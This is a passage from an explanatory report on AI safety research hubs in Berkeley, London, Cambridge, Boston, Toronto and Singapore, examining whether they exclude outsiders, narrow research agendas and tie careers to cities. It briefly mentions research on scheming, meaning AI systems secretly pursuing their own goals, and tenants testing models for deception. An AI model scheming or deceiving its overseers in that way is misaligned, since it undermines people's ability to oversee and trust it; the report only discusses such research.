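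To test whether a hub excludes people without contacts, it would be necessary to compare them with equally good applicants who have contacts. The hub could remove names and references from the applications, ask outside researchers to score the work, and compare its own decisions on applicants with similar scores. If it had accepted half of the connected applicants with middling scores but only a fifth of the unconnected ones, the contacts would almost certainly have mattered. None of the three main hubs has published anything like this. The comparison would still miss people who never apply because no recruiter approached them and they didn't know the hub existed.

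In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the journalist Celia Ford reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. That rate alone wouldn't show that the field has narrowed, because any programme with so many applicants has to turn away good people, however fairly it chooses.

Ford's interview with Alex Altair shows how people without contacts can lose out even when nobody means to exclude them. Altair, an independent researcher, had recently chosen members for his new team, Dovetail. He found it much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the beginning. That is sensible for one person hiring a small team, but if most founders do the same, a stranger may never get the first job that would make them known.

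A hub could reduce the problem by vetting people once for all its tenants. It can also give founders the network that Fox and colleagues argue many of them lack. This is the best reply to the charge that hubs exclude people, and the help that Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact report getting at LISA supports it. But once tenants start hiring people they meet at lunch, anyone LISA has rejected is worse off than before, because some of those jobs would otherwise have gone to outside applicants.

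Whether a hub widens the field depends on whom it admits. A MATS graduate already has a mentor, a cohort and probably a reference, so a desk at LISA only modestly expands their contacts. An engineer from an insurance company who has been reading about alignment in the evenings would gain far more. LISA's entry requirements favour the MATS graduate, though the engineer may find a referee at one of its talks.

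### Whether research agendas converged

Ford's main concern is that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, they can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can come to dominate. She discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder, so she was criticizing a network that helps fund her own publication. She also acknowledges the arrangement's strengths, including fast research that anyone can read for free.

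Her main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by how its internal parts work. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study how computers process language complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream academic venues and kept rediscovering existing methods.

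She also cites a paper on research into scheming, meaning AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. It compares this research with attempts to teach apes language about fifty years ago, when sincere researchers read too much into what the animals did. The paper argues that safety researchers run the same risk because a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community wrote most of the papers on scheming. It takes the danger of scheming seriously and calls for more rigorous studies.

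David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had earlier asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. Some said they were too busy or didn't know how to write such papers. Another common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A hub could easily encourage that attitude, since many of those people eat lunch together there, but years on one online forum could have the same effect.

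Some readers, in comments published by Transformer, thought the criticism was a few years out of date. One said that field-building organizations used to recruit mainly from EA and the rationality community but now look elsewhere, and gave BlueDot Impact's paid LinkedIn advertisements as an example. The same reader pointed to the range of research agendas and organizations, from companies and government institutes to universities and independent researchers, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison.

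Another reader noted that the UK AI Security Institute had held a conference to involve academics and had run a £15 million grant round, which attracted twice as many projects worth funding as it could afford. Both are useful examples of people outside the usual network taking part, though neither involved a hub. The reader also claimed that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, but MATS's figures for its 2024 extension are too unclear to confirm this.

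Some commenters defended the field, but one who runs a safety programme agreed that it spends too little time checking its assumptions. He recalled a sudden increase in interpretability teams at AI Safety Camp in 2021, and attributed it to attractive articles that OpenAI had promoted. His account makes it harder to blame hubs, because Lightcone opened only in August 2021 and LISA two years later. Interpretability had begun to grow popular before most of today's residents joined a hub. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its interpretability work, so at least one large group was willing to move away from a popular idea.

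Researchers who studied the culture of AI safety offer a broader explanation. They describe the field as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. After examining online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions, they concluded that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might find a forum through a university group, choose a career because of discussions there, and later read the forum's research while working at an AI company. Members take the community's ideas with them as they move into companies, universities and policy organizations.

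These researchers did not examine shared offices, and a student in a town without a hub can take part in all four things they did examine. Their explanation might account for much of the agreement that critics see among residents. Ford discusses buildings directly, but together with funding, friendships, romantic relationships and forums, so her examples can't show how much each contributes. Neither analysis compares people who work in hubs with similar people who don't.

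A better test would measure how varied a hub's research is and follow it over time. One simple measure is the chance that two residents picked at random work on different agendas:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of residents working on one agenda. If four agendas have a quarter of the residents each, D is 0.75. If one agenda has 70% after two years and the others have 10% each, D falls to 0.48. But the whole field may have narrowed too. If a similar group outside the hub also started at 0.75 and ended with shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, its D would be 0.58. D would then have fallen by 0.10 more in the hub than outside it, and only that difference could be due to the office.

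Even then, the hub may have admitted more people from the popular agenda, and residents may not have persuaded one another. A long-time Lightcone resident advised someone planning another alignment office to select people who want to understand agents (systems that act to achieve goals) instead of people who want to reduce existential risk. An office that followed this advice would have narrow interests from its first day, and a reader strongly objected to locking in one way of doing safety research. To separate the two causes, a hub would have to record both what its new members work on and how often its existing members change subject. None of the three main hubs has published either.

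LISA's written policy for this problem was to support many agendas and expect some to fail. Fox and colleagues argued that nobody knows which agendas will succeed and that the most useful ones may not exist yet. The number of agendas matters less than how different their assumptions are. Suppose LISA houses five agendas that each have a 10% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the probability is only 10%.

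LISA's first tenants did varied work, from testing models for deception to running introductory courses. But Fox and colleagues planned to regularly ask people which areas of safety research have the most impact and to adjust LISA's support accordingly. If they mostly ask people in the network, this could reduce that variety by moving support towards whatever is already popular. They wanted to guard against groupthink by encouraging humility and curiosity, which is a good aim but doesn't give anyone a way to notice if the policy is failing.

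A shared funder doesn't have to produce a single agenda either. In 2025, Jaan Tallinn supported groups with at least three quite different ideas about what the field needs to find out. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists his grant of $165,000 for a network's technical research on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. It also lists recommended grants of $548,000 for METR, which tests finished models, and $276,000 for Timaeus, which studies how models change during training.

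### Berkeley, London and other cities

Berkeley had alignment organizations and London had the major AI companies before anyone opened a hub in either city. The hubs probably made both cities more attractive, but some of their residents would have moved there anyway.

The hubs may have tied careers more closely to their cities. One could test this by comparing researchers who can't move, because of young children or visa problems, with similar colleagues who can. If the first group left the field more often, and the gap grew after the hubs opened, that would suggest the hubs had this effect. Nobody seems to have collected this information. There is some evidence that people can work away from the hubs. Many fellows in MATS's 2024 extension worked remotely, and Timaeus started without an office. In a job advertisement for late 2025, Kairos offered new staff an office in Berkeley, London or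 Cambridge, Massachusetts, or coworking space in another city.

New hubs in other cities give people more choice about where to live. Whether they bring different people into the field depends on who pays for them and who joins.

Open Philanthropy helped set up a hub in Cambridge, England. Good Ventures' *Meridian* (2024) lists a grant of £704,607 over three years for a shared space there, covering office expenses, salaries and events. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* describes a further £164,884 for a network of students and professionals that now operates under Meridian. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub works with the university's students and researchers and aims to build a reliable route from education to jobs. Meridian also teaches a course on language models in a lecture room at the university's engineering department, where students can find it without knowing anyone in Berkeley.

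Meridian's funding has become more varied than that of most hubs. Its job advertisement for a *Director of Finance & Operations* mentions about £4 million from government bodies, research councils and major philanthropic organizations. If that figure includes both Open Philanthropy grants, they make up just over a fifth of it, though some of the other philanthropic money could come from the same source. Research councils judge proposals in their own ways, so their support suggests Meridian could persuade people outside the usual network.

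Meridian's recruitment has been more conventional. In April 2025 it ran a one-week programme to help researchers turn ideas into proposals that funders might support. The programme was for people who had completed MATS, ARENA or similar training. Another programme had therefore already found and selected them, though they do need help between learning about the field and getting a first grant.

Open Philanthropy paid for student groups' offices in the Boston area. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) lists $612,470 for the office and operating costs of MIT AI Alignment. Open Philanthropy gave another $143,751 to rent space for the same group and $151,678 to lease an office for its counterpart at Harvard. The three grants total about $908,000. They made it easier for students to start work on alignment without leaving Boston, but graduates would still have needed somewhere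 to work.

In *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?*, Topaz and Covarrubias (2025) asked who would use a hub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, modelled on Constellation and LISA. They mainly wanted professionals, but also expected students, professors and new organizations without an office. They expected to charge organizations standard rates and offer more flexible terms to academics and people with small budgets. They hadn't yet committed to a lease. The office in Kairos's later job advertisement may be the one they proposed or another nearby.

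The Boston proposal clearly came from within the existing network. The post about it also advertised a job at Kairos, which runs the Generator Residency with Constellation. Kairos has since raised $50 million and started hiring for ten roles, so it has the means to open an office even if the original plan was never carried out.

Toronto's hub, Trajectory Labs, has been open since 1 January 2025. Open Philanthropy funds the hub, which gives more than 30 people free, round-the-clock access to a downtown office and holds community lunches twice a week. The founders believed Toronto had a lot of unused potential. Most of the full-time practitioners there work independently or remotely for non-profits, so the office gives colleagues to people who would otherwise work alone. It also admits students, volunteers and people who are changing careers.

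Trajectory Labs' announcement describes seven members as examples. Five had ties to organizations also linked to the older hubs or their programmes: MATS, AI Safety Camp, Epoch, FAR AI and Apart Research, which runs hackathons and helps new researchers. The other two were a doctoral student at the University of Toronto and an independent researcher changing careers. Trajectory Labs may have picked members with well-known affiliations to attract readers, so the share across the whole office is probably lower than five in seven. Still, the office seems to have done more to help people in the existing network stay in Toronto than to create a separate network.

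The Singapore AI Safety Hub had a different funder but similar connections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn give it $336,000, including $36,000 to match other donations. The same round included $919,000 for FAR AI and $1,311,000 for Lightcone. At the hub's launch party, the members who gave talks came from FAR AI, Apart Research, Truthful AI, The Future Society and PlethorAI. FAR AI later chose Singapore for its first office abroad and wants to use the city as a long-term base in Asia, according to *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*.

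The hub's fellowship has reached further. Singapore AI Safety Hub's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* lists mentors from Tsinghua and Fudan, two leading Chinese universities, and from the National University of Singapore, Oxford and FAR AI. Fellows receive 5,000 Singapore dollars a month, housing, travel and up to US$30,000 for computing. A fellow working with a mentor at Fudan is likely to meet researchers who have never visited Constellation, and to hear different objections from them. The fellowship began on 21 September 2026 and runs until 4 December, so it is too early to know whether these contacts will lead to lasting collaborations. Fellows must also live in Singapore throughout, which rules out some of the people who couldn't move to Berkeley.
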